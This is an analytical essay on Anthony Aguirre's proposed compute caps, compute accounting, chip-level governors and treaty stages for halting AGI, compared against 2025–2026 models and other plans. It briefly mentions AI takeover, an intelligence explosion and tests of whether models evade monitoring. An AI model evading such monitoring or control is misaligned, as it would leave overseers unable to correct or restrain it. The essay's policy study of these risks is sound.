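# Keep the Future Human's policy proposals: compute caps, compute accounting and AGI liability

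## How the caps got their numbers, November 2023 to March 2025

*Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, is an essay of about sixty pages on how governments could stop the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than human experts and institutions at nearly all intellectual tasks. Aguirre is a professor of physics at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and co-founder and executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. According to the essay's home page, he also helped create the forecasting platform Metaculus. The views in the essay are his own, and he describes them as compatible with the institute's.

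He argues for stopping because people could not keep control of a system that far outruns them in speed and complexity, and because competition between companies and between states would push each of them to hand over more and more decisions anyway. He thinks most of this would hold even if researchers learned to make AI reliably do what people want. He proposes "Tool AI" in place of AGI, meaning powerful systems that stay under human control. His "gate closure" is the set of limits that would keep AGI and superintelligence from being built. Two of those limits are numerical caps, one on the computation that goes into an AI system and one on the speed at which the system runs.

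### Training, inference and AGI

Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks, mathematical structures that contain billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Developers train a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights so that it scores better at some task. Running the network to get an output is called inference. Training and inference both consist of arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP measure the total amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure its speed.

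In the chapter *Key aspects of how modern general AI systems are made*, Aguirre puts the training of models such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, with GPT-4 itself at about 2 × 10^25. He measures speed relative to human thought. The original GPT-4 took 560 trillion operations to produce one token (a word or piece of a word), and keeping up with human thought takes about seven tokens a second, which works out to a little under 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Aguirre writes 3 × 10^15, but gives a rough range of 10^15 to 10^16 for human text speed.

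Models that work through long chains of reasoning before they answer, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1, need far more computation per question, and their answers improve as they use more. A cap on training alone would still let developers increase capability this way, so one use for a second cap, on computation speed, is to limit it.

As for AGI, Aguirre finds "human-level AI" a poor definition, because people differ so much in ability and because AI already exceeds them at some tasks while trailing at others. He defines AGI by the overlap of three properties, and the essay's *Appendixes* spell out when each counts as strong:

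- Autonomy: the system carries out many-step tasks or consequential actions in the world without significant human oversight, as a self-driving car does.
- Generality: it handles a wide range of tasks, including some that its makers never trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies.
- Intelligence: it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, as AlphaFold does in predicting the structure of proteins.

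None of these examples combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. The self-driving car and AlphaFold are narrow, and Aguirre rates GPT-4 as weak in both autonomy and intelligence.

The chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets a higher bar than the appendix. It defines "full" AGI as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no single person can do. A system could therefore be AGI under the appendix's definition but only "partial" AGI under the chapter's. This doesn't affect the caps, which refer to neither definition.

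### Why limit computation

Forbidding superintelligence directly would require a test for it, and Aguirre doubts that anyone could write a good one. Experts do not agree on what AGI is, and developers cannot foresee what a general system will be able to do. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to produce text, and it gained abilities that OpenAI had neither planned nor predicted. A capability test would also come only after the system exists, when its owner has spent a great deal on it and wants to use it, and when someone may leak or steal it. Developers can, however, estimate the computation in a training run before it begins.

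In *How to not build AGI*, the policy chapter, Aguirre gives three reasons for limiting computation. One is that computation tracks capability. For a given design, more training computation reliably raises scores on well-defined measures. The link is looser for broader abilities. He thinks larger models will almost certainly gain new ones, but that it is hard to predict which. He describes computation as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and concedes that this makes a cap "a somewhat blunt tool".

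Computation can also be measured. With good counting rules, auditors can establish whether a run passed 10^27 FLOP far more easily than whether the resulting system is superintelligent. Aguirre wants the limits on superintelligence to be as unambiguous as possible, because rival states will accept them only if each can verify that the others comply.

Large-scale computation is also scarce because it requires chips that very few companies can produce, whereas anyone can copy software at almost no cost and send it across a border. ASML alone makes the machines that etch advanced chips, TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the chips, and a handful of firms such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design them. Aguirre compares computation on this scale to enriched uranium, but considers the chips easier to manage because manufacturers can build locks into them.

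Aguirre acknowledges that two of these grounds weaken with time. He cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier models improved at that rate, a developer under a fixed cap could do after two and a half years what would have taken ten times the cap at the start. The same study found that the cost of a given performance fell by about 30 percent a year, so the rules would eventually apply to small clusters and perhaps single chips. He proposes letting the authorities adjust the caps. If computation ever stops mattering much, he would fall back on rules based on capability or risk, which would bring back the difficulties of definition that the caps had avoided.

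### From letters to numbers

Aguirre posted four versions of the essay on the preprint server arXiv. The versions from November 2023 and early 2024 left both limits unspecified, as N yottaFLOP for training and M petaFLOP/s for inference. (One yottaFLOP is 10^24 FLOP; one petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s.) They would have required companies to register any training run above a hundredth of the training limit. In a footnote, Aguirre used 10 yottaFLOP and 10 petaFLOP/s as example limits to show that the caps would barely affect ordinary hardware buyers. The RTX 4090, then a top consumer graphics card, ran at a thirtieth of the example inference limit and would have needed about a thousand years to reach the example training limit.

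The first definite caps appeared in September 2024, and the March 2025 version raised both. The table also converts the caps into hardware, assuming that Nvidia's H100, the common AI chip of the time, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s.

| Version | Training cap | Speed cap | H100 chips at the speed cap | Time to reach the training cap at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, early 2024 | N yottaFLOP | M petaFLOP/s | open | open |
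| September 2024 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^16 FLOP/s | 10 | 317 years |
| March 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 116 days |

So the training cap rose tenfold and the speed cap ten-thousandfold.

The March 2025 training cap of 10^27 FLOP comes with at least a short explanation. Aguirre notes that no developer had yet put that much computation into a system, and that a larger or smaller number might prove right as people learn how capability grows with computation. The cap was about fifty times the compute used to train GPT-4. The September 2024 cap was at the top of his range for existing models, and it matched the threshold above which the 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded, required developers to report a model. A ban at that level would have stopped growth in training compute roughly where it was, while the March 2025 cap left room for another large increase. Registration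 in the March 2025 version starts at 10^25 FLOP, one hundredth of the cap, which is the same ratio as in the drafts.

He gives no such explanation for the speed cap. When he sets it at 10^20 FLOP/s, he neither gives a reason for the figure nor mentions the earlier one.

### The caps in hardware

The September 2024 speed cap is equivalent to ten H100s, little more than one standard eight-chip server. A university department could own that many, but only governments and the largest companies could own 100,000. Reaching a given speed takes fewer of the newer chips. Aguirre estimates that about 100 of Nvidia's B200 chips, worth some $5 million, deliver 10^18 FLOP/s, so the full speed cap would take 10,000 of them, at around $500 million. His estimate makes one B200 as fast as ten H100s, but such comparisons depend on the precision of the arithmetic, which he says can change a chip's speed by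 a factor of ten or more. He proposes 16-bit numbers as the standard for counting operations.

Running at full speed, 100,000 H100s would reach the March 2025 speed cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. At that rate, they would reach the training cap of 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or 116 days. At 40 percent of their rated speed, they would take 290 days. The reporting thresholds, 10^25 FLOP and 10^18 FLOP/s, have the same ratio, so 1,000 H100s at full speed would also take 116 days to reach the training threshold.

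The September 2024 caps would have let a developer train a model on tens of thousands of chips but run it, as a single system, on no more than ten. The later caps would let a developer run the largest lawful model on the entire cluster that trained it. Aguirre may have chosen 10^20 FLOP/s for this reason, though he does not say so.

### Human speed

One early aim of the plan was to keep AI near human speed, and a cap of 10^16 FLOP/s suits that aim well. It is the top of the range that Aguirre's first draft gave for human text speed, 10^15 to 10^16. Under that cap, the original GPT-4 could produce about 18 tokens a second, two and a half times the human pace. Under the later cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, it could produce nearly 180,000 tokens a second, about 25,000 times the human pace, most plausibly as a great many copies running in parallel. Measured by plain text, that is far more than the speedup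 in the example Aguirre uses to show why nobody could control a superintelligence, in which the reader runs a company where everyone else works a hundred times faster.

The result is very different for reasoning models. In a footnote, Aguirre estimates that o3 spent 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each question of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. Competent people answer one in 10 to 100 seconds, so matching their speed requires between 10^19 and 10^21 FLOP/s. Aguirre settles on about 10^20, which equals the cap. Under the September 2024 limit, o3 would have needed between 28 hours and 12 days per puzzle.

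OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, between the two versions, so reasoning models may well be why the number changed. This is a guess, because Aguirre never connects the footnote with the cap. The footnote also does not quite match his main text, where he writes that reasoning takes hundreds or thousands of times more speed to match a person. The footnote's 10^20 FLOP/s is ten thousand to a hundred thousand times his figure for text.

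If the guess is right and the cap means human pace on hard puzzles, it preserves the early aim only for models that need as much compute to run as o3 did at the start of 2025. That requirement can fall quickly. By Aguirre's figures, a version of Meta's Llama that performed about as well as GPT-4 matched human pace on text at 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of what GPT-4 needed. An equal saving in reasoning would let a system under the same cap work through puzzles at ten times human pace.

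Aguirre does not expect caps of this size to prevent AGI. He writes that a limit on computation is unlikely to stop AGI powerful enough to disrupt society or cause acute harm unless the limit is "quite low". He relies on the caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and on legal liability and regulation to deal with AGI. Detailed schemes for liability and regulation first appeared in March 2025, in the same version that loosened the caps. They have to provide much of the protection against AGI that a cap of ten chips might have provided by itself.

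### The four measures of March 2025

- **Compute accounting.** A standards organisation defines how to count the computation behind AI systems, and developers report to a regulator every model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s.
- **Compute caps.** Countries that host AI systems impose hard limits of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind any output and 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed of producing outputs, both adjustable.
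- **Enhanced liability.** Those who build or operate systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable answer for the harm these cause without proof of fault, and a claimant can recover the whole sum from any responsible party.
- **Tiered safety regulation.** Requirements grow with a system's capability and risk, from none for the weakest systems to approval before training for AGI and prohibition for anything above the caps.

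## Counting compute, and what the caps would have stopped by December 2026

To enforce a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a regulator has to know which FLOP to count. Developers usually report the compute used in a single training run. That figure omits, for example, the compute a larger model used to write the training data, so a developer could stay under a cap by shifting compute there. Appendix A of *Keep the Future Human* tries to prevent this by starting from an AI system's output and counting backwards through the compute used to produce it.

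### The counting rules

The "compute causal graph" of an output is the set of digital computations that could have changed the output if their results had been different. It includes running the model, training it and preparing its data. A computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it had no effect. If another AI system produced some of the data, the computation behind that system counts too, and so on back to the point where a human significantly changed the input.

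Aguirre derives three quantities from this graph. Training Compute is all the computation that went into a finished model. Output Compute is all the computation that went into one output, including the Training Compute of every model that contributed to it. The Inference Compute Rate is the computation spent on the next output divided by the time between outputs. In the simple case of one network trained on human-written data, Training Compute is the figure that developers already report. When that network runs steadily, its Inference Compute Rate is about the speed of the cluster it runs on.

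Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, adds to the original model's total. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher", and the student's total includes the teacher's training compute. If training the teacher took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, generating the data took 10^25 and the student's own run took 5 × 10^25, the student's total is 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about eleven times its own run. Each total measures the computation behind one model. Adding up the totals of ten such students would count the teacher's training ten times and overstate how much compute the company used.

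### Gaps in the definitions

The policy chapter of *Keep the Future Human* limits the computation behind any output, while Appendixes B and D limit Training Compute. The difference matters when models work together or for a long time. Under the appendixes, two models trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP each would both be lawful, but an answer they produced jointly would have 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP behind it, which exceeds the chapter's limit of 10^27. A single model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP would reach that limit after working on one problem for eleven and a half days at the full speed cap without human input.

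Appendix A also leaves out of its count the compute for models that a developer trains and then discards on the basis of human judgment. Some rule like this seems necessary, or a laboratory's failed experiments might all count against its next model. But a developer could train nine models at 9 × 10^26 FLOP each, keep the best one and report only a ninth of the compute it used. The exemption would not apply if the developer let an AI system choose which model to keep.

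The backward count gets longer as AI does more of the work. A training run depends on its code, so if a model wrote that code, the model's own Training Compute belongs in the total. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly involved in building their own successors. If every generation uses 10^26 FLOP and draws on the one before it, the tenth reaches the cap, although each run used only a tenth of it. How far back the count goes depends on the meaning of "a significant change" by a human, which Appendix A doesn't define. It's unclear whether an engineer who reviews AI-written code and edits a few lines would reset the count.

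Number formats are an easier problem to solve. Aguirre's estimate that one B200 matches ten H100s seems to mix 16-bit and 4-bit speeds. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 10^15 FLOP/s and the B200 at about 2.25 × 10^15 with 16-bit numbers, so matching 1,000 H100s would take about 440 B200s. The B200 approaches ten times the H100's 16-bit speed only with 4-bit numbers, which are faster to process but less precise. In the 16-bit terms that Aguirre prefers, the speed cap equals about 44,000 B200s, not 10,000.

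The speed gap between number formats is growing. In a LessWrong discussion started by backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that Nvidia's Rubin chips run 8-bit arithmetic 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit, while older chips ran it twice as fast. A counting standard would need a conversion rate between formats, and Appendix A doesn't include one.

### Reporting, and how other rules count

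Aguirre wants standards organisations to settle such details, first the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the United States and then international bodies. Developers of models above the reporting thresholds (10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s) would at first file well-documented, good-faith estimates each quarter. The requirements would rise in stages until every output carried a cryptographic attestation of its FLOP and FLOP/s, which the chips would have to support. Developers would also estimate the energy use and financial cost of each additional output. Developers of smaller models could use the same reports to claim a safe harbour from strict liability.

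The European Union already counts training compute for its AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. A recital of the Act includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, but does not mention training the model that generated the data. On a plain reading, the student model in the example above would count as 6 × 10^25 FLOP under the Act and 5.6 × 10^26 under Appendix A. Both figures exceed the 10^25 threshold, but the difference could easily determine whether a model breaks a cap.

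The two approaches also differ on fine-tuning. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Appendix A has no such threshold, so a company that added 2 × 10^25 FLOP to a model trained with 9.9 × 10^26 FLOP would cross the cap.

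The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, has published its own guidelines for counting compute. Aguirre thinks they are less precise than his proposal and leave out more computation.

### Models of 2025 and 2026 against the training cap

The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, half of Aguirre's cap. It also found that the training compute of leading models was growing about fivefold a year. On that trend, the largest run would have passed 10^27 FLOP around December 2025 and reached about 5 × 10^27 a year later.

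No developer appears to have disclosed a model that large, and the best evidence from 2026 suggests that training runs were smaller. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published internal data on the company's models back to 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. His colleague Sam McCandlish wrote at about the same time that people tend to overestimate the training compute of Claude models. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP per training run, and many used far less, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). backslashN reports a later clarification that this figure includes training after pretraining.

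Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are probably exceptions that took more. He also guesses at a figure for the company's next large model, whose pretraining Anthropic has delayed by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. His guesses appear below beside the better-supported figures.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Share of the 10^27 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
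| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | Aguirre's figure | 2% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate | 50% |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10^26 | Anthropic's statement | under 10% |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 3 × 10^26 | Nesov's guess | 30% |
| Anthropic's next large model (2027) | 1.5 × 10^27 | Nesov's guess | 150% |

Based on public figures, the training cap would not have stopped any model by December 2026, though it might stop one in 2027. This is uncertain because Anthropic's figure is for single runs, and a count under Appendix A would add the compute used for any earlier Claude models that supplied data or code. The statement also doesn't specify a number format, as Nesov notes. The speed cap is harder to test because there seem to be no public figures for the computation rate of individual systems.

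Models became much more capable over the same period. On Anthropic's internal index, which combines many benchmarks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scores 140.5 and OpenAI's o3 scores 149. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4, and an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 scores 186.3, as 凤凰网 reports. If Nesov's guesses are even roughly right, the whole advance up to Fable 5.2 took place well under the cap. This fits Aguirre's expectation that a cap of this size would not prevent AGI, but it also raises the question of how long the same cap can prevent superintelligence.

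### Algorithmic progress

A fixed cap becomes less strict every year as algorithms improve. Aguirre cites a rate of algorithmic progress of 2.5 times a year, which compounds to a factor of five between March 2025, when the essay came out, and December 2026. At that rate, a developer could do with 2 × 10^26 FLOP what had taken 10^27 when the essay was published. A 2024 Epoch AI estimate for language models, that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, implies 1.6 × 10^26. The cap would have to fall to around these figures to stay as strict as it was at the start.

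Even then, most of the 2026 Claude models would be allowed. Grok 4 would be forbidden, although newer Claude models that used a fifth of its computation or less are more capable. Lowering the cap would therefore forbid some older, weaker systems before the strongest new ones.

Progress may also have sped up. Nesov thinks methods that became available during 2026 make a given amount of computation worth about three times as much. METR, an independent evaluator, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than before. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. METR did not find a matching acceleration in capability scores, which makes it hard to turn the result into a yearly rate. Kaplan goes further. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more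 than 10^26 FLOP in one run, even without limiting the pace of its own research.

Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a design saves almost nothing at 10^20 FLOP but makes a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient. Developers under a cap could not benefit from methods that only help above it, so the cap's protection would weaken more slowly than progress at ever larger scales suggests. Nobody seems to have measured how much more slowly.

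backslashN worries that small training runs undermine treaties that rely on monitoring large clusters. A cluster just under Aguirre's reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s would need more than three years at full speed to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, but less than eight months for a run of 2 × 10^25. Monitoring at that threshold would still slow down a secret project that needed 10^26 FLOP, but it would do much less to slow one that could match the frontier with a fifth of that.

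### Filter or ban

The published objections to compute thresholds predate these figures. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss dangerous models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, objected that laws based on pretraining scale would miss models that improve by reasoning at length before they answer. Aguirre's scheme partly meets Caputo's objection, since Training Compute includes later stages of training and the speed cap covers reasoning. It addresses Hooker's objection only by revising the numbers.

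Defenders of compute thresholds usually make weaker claims for them than Aguirre's proposal requires. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommend using training compute as an initial filter to select models for closer scrutiny, because regulators can measure it early and cheaply. They advise against using it alone to decide what a developer must do. According to LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, courts and regulators might treat training compute as a rough guide to risk even without a formal threshold.

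If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork, and if it misses too much, regulators can lower the threshold. A ban that makes the same mistakes forbids something useful or permits something dangerous. The argument for a filter therefore supports Aguirre's reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP much better than his cap of 10^27. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also called for laws to apply from 10^25 FLOP, whereas California and New York use 10^26.

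OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers base common limits partly on pretraining loss. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computation, which is why a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers it to compute. But it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a better loss than o3 but a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss could block GPT-4.5 and allow the more capable o3. Kaplan objects that developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost. He would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much of the research AI is doing.

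### Counting the whole research budget

Single runs have stayed fairly small, but total spending on computation has risen sharply. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, puts the company's spending on computation and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At an assumed $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent of rated speed, $10 billion buys about 7 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for seventy runs of 10^26. Part of the money pays for serving customers. Much of the rest presumably goes to experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which is why Kaplan still regards computation as perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

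Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose to limit this wider use. Their plan, from the AI Futures Project, starts with disclosure in three steps:

1. A company logs every workload on its chips, with the chip-hours used and details such as the user, the model and whether the results feed into training.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the work into what improves AI capabilities and what doesn't, using both AI and human classifiers. It also estimates how much hardware stands idle.
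3. It publishes the resulting shares, and an independent auditor verifies them.

The company then moves computation from capabilities research to customers and safety work. In the authors' illustration, capabilities research starts with 64 percent of all computation. They estimate that a 15 percent cap on computation for capabilities, beginning in January 2027, would cause about a year's delay in an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI.

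Larsen and Dean's plan would count discarded trials and thousands of small experiments that each fall far below 10^27 FLOP. A company could no longer avoid the limit by finding a more efficient way to train its final model. But the plan loses much of the clarity that led Aguirre to choose computation, because capabilities work, as Larsen and Dean concede, has no crisp definition and many borderline cases. Anthropic already publishes a snapshot of how it allocates its computation and plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, so at least the disclosure part of the plan has a precedent.

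Capping the share of compute used for capabilities research also doesn't limit total compute. Cutting that share from 64 to 15 percent reduces capabilities research by a little more than a factor of four, but Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, 15 percent of next year's budget would buy almost as much research as 64 percent of this year's. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement.

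## Enforcing the caps through chips, national rules and a treaty

Enforcing a cap on computation requires detecting breaches and stopping them. *Keep the Future Human* proposes building much of this enforcement into AI chips, backed by national law and eventually a treaty.

### The key inside the chip

The scheme in *Keep the Future Human* relies on a feature that most modern phones already have. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret number, called a private key, that outsiders cannot read. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can check which chip a message came from. The chip also accepts only approved versions of its basic software, so a buyer can't install a version that lacks the controls. Apple can lock stolen devices remotely in this way, and IBM and Intel sell server hardware with extra capacity that they unlock later.

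The "governor" checks the signatures and grants permissions. By default this would be the company that sells the chips. Aguirre lists five functions that it could use:

- **Location.** The chip proves roughly where it is, and can shut down in the wrong place.
- **Permitted connections.** The chip exchanges data only with other chips on a fixed list, which limits the size of a cluster.
- **Metered use.** The governor licenses a certain amount of computation, and the chip stops when it has used this up.
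- **Speed limit.** The chips cannot run a model faster than a set rate.
- **Attested training.** The chips produce signed proof of the code, data and amount of computation behind a model.

Metering works best when each licence permits only a small amount of computation. A cluster running at the speed cap of 10^20 FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so a governor who renewed its licence daily could keep a run from exceeding the 10^27 FLOP training cap by more than one percent. With monthly licences, the run could exceed the cap by about a quarter.

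Lists of permitted connections restrict training because large runs need very fast links between chips. They would restrict it less if developers learned to spread a run over many small clusters with slower links. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, new chips' performance at running models can improve by much more than their FLOP/s. The speed limit, which is set in FLOP/s, would not capture that improvement even if every meter were accurate.

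A meter also can't show whether a trillion operations were used for one model or fifty, or which older models supplied the training data. The counting rules in Appendix A depend on that history, so applying them also requires attested training.

### Locating a chip

To locate a chip, a station sends it a message and times the signed reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 km, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a reply that fast to a station in Kuala Lumpur would show that the chip was not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland.

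A slow reply proves much less, because signals in glass fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light and network equipment adds further delay. Every extra millisecond adds 150 km to the possible distance. These delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer, so regulators would need stations fairly close to the data centres they check. Aguirre mentions GPS as another method, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data-centre walls.

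Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip can't reply quickly enough to appear closer than it is, but anyone who extracted its key could reply from a different machine. Phone locks mostly have to resist thieves, whereas AI chips would have to protect their keys for years in buildings controlled by the people they restrict, who might work for a government.

### From a US request to an international agency

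Appendix B of *Keep the Future Human* gives an example of how governments could introduce the caps in four stages. In the first, the US executive branch cites national security and asks companies to halt any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips manufactured there. The US government also encourages other countries to do the same and warns that it may lift the pause if they refuse. The request does not mention the speed cap, and it would not cover a foreign company that did no business in the United States and used Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, where TSMC produces most of them.

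The second stage turns the request into binding rules within about a year. Developers register training runs above 10^25 FLOP with a US agency. Chipmakers that operate in the United States or sell to its government must add the controls, partly through software updates to existing chips. Any cluster that has high-speed links and can reach 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) then needs regular permission from a remote governor, who reports the total computation to the agency.

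This gives great power to the governors and to the US government behind them. The rule applies to manufacturers wherever their chips end up, so an American company could apparently shut down a data centre in Europe or the Gulf. The default choice of governor is also awkward because Google, which designs its own AI chips and trains its Gemini models on them, would be supervising itself.

In the third stage, the United States, China and any other countries that can make advanced chips negotiate an agreement. They create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Each member imposes rules on its own chipmakers that are at least as strict as the American ones. The governors start reporting to the international agency as well as to their national one, but each member still controls the governors on its own territory. Members receive technical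 support and use export controls to restrict the supply of advanced chips to countries that stay out.

In the fourth stage, chips report directly to the international agency, so a government can no longer alter the figures on the way. The agency and its members agree on limits, which become law in every member country. The agency can lower the caps as algorithms improve, or raise them if developers can offer something like provable safety. The IAEA has no comparable power to set limits. Appendix B doesn't include voting rules, so it is unclear whether the United States or China could veto a change.

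A footnote in the policy chapter suggests that several governors could share control of a chip, which would run only with signatures from a set number of them. Requiring both an American and a Chinese signature for every large cluster would let either country shut down the other's data centres, while requiring only one of the two would let each country license itself. If the agency were a third governor and any two signatures were enough, neither country alone could license itself or block a run, but the two together could overrule the agency.

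### How many companies have to cooperate

Aguirre claims that once a legal limit exists, only a handful of large companies need to cooperate in verifying it. This is largely right for new chips, because ASML, TSMC and Nvidia each dominate their stage of production. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced chips at more than 90 percent in 2023.

Bogaart and colleagues also report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, chips from the most recent year will make up about 60 percent of all the capacity ever sold, and chips from the most recent two years 84 percent. A rule that covered only new chips would therefore reach most of the world's computing capacity within a year or two. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the capacity sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent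 to China, so US law alone could cover most of that capacity.

But enforcement also depends on the chips that escape it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that Chinese records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia from April 2024 to June 2025, while Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At Stewart's prices of $80,000 to $150,000 per server, the difference is 21,000 to 40,000 servers. The gap is consistent with established smuggling cases but doesn't prove smuggling. A cluster at the 10^18 FLOP/s threshold needs only 125 servers with eight H100s each. According to CSIS, the Chinese company Huawei has also allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. If so, even a cooperative manufacturer may not know who its customers are.

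China also has its own supply of AI chips, which Huawei designs and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can produce. The second-stage US rules would not bind Chinese companies that neither operate in the United States nor sell to its government, so only the Chinese government could impose the controls on them. The concentrated supply chain would make a treaty much easier to verify, but the treaty would still need China to join.

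### Privacy, state control and cheaper hardware

Aguirre expects people to object that the scheme invades privacy. He replies that it would affect few organisations, that governors could receive usage figures without seeing data or models, and that outsiders could inspect the reporting software. This is a good answer for metering but a weaker one for the counting rules, because a regulator tracing which models helped to build another needs to know far more about a company's work than how many operations its chips performed.

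He also concedes that the scheme looks a lot like nationalising computation, but argues that this would be much safer than a merger of governments and AI companies that put the most powerful AI itself under state control. Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, takes the danger more seriously. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he favours building the ability to restrain AI but worries that international restraint could concentrate power and give up ground to authoritarian governments.

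Carlsmith also distinguishes halting progress from approving further steps once they are safe. Approval is harder to organise among rivals, because an international body could hardly judge a system's safety unless members shared algorithms and other secrets. Under Appendix B, the agency would have to make this kind of judgement whenever it considered raising a cap, though lowering one would require much less trust.

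Cheaper hardware would gradually bring more people under the rules. At Aguirre's price of about $50,000 per B200, and counting in 16-bit operations, a cluster fast enough to need a governor costs about $22 million. If the cost of that speed fell by 30 percent a year, the rate Aguirre cites, it would be about $620,000 after ten years, which many universities and small companies could afford. He replies that the caps would still give people valuable time to learn more about AI and decide what to allow.

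The price of using AI is falling much faster than that. Stewart reports an estimate by Epoch AI's David Roodman and Luke Emberson that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year. Much of this drop presumably comes from better models and software, which metering can't detect.

### Two stricter plans

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, has similar aims but relies on more centralised institutions. It would put all frontier AI development under a single international entity and ban certain kinds of system outright, whereas Aguirre would let companies keep developing AI under graduated rules. Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, but thinks it would take even more political will and coordination than his own plan. Having one organisation do all frontier development would avoid some of the difficulty of comparing secret systems,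 but it would also concentrate power more than Appendix B does.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, and its limits are far lower than Aguirre's:

| | Aguirre | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Largest lawful training run | 10^27 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
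| Clusters under supervision | about 1,000 H100s and above | more than 16 H100s or equivalent |
| Time for a cluster at that size to reach the training limit, at full speed | 32 years | 2 years |
| Research on better algorithms | unrestricted | partly prohibited |

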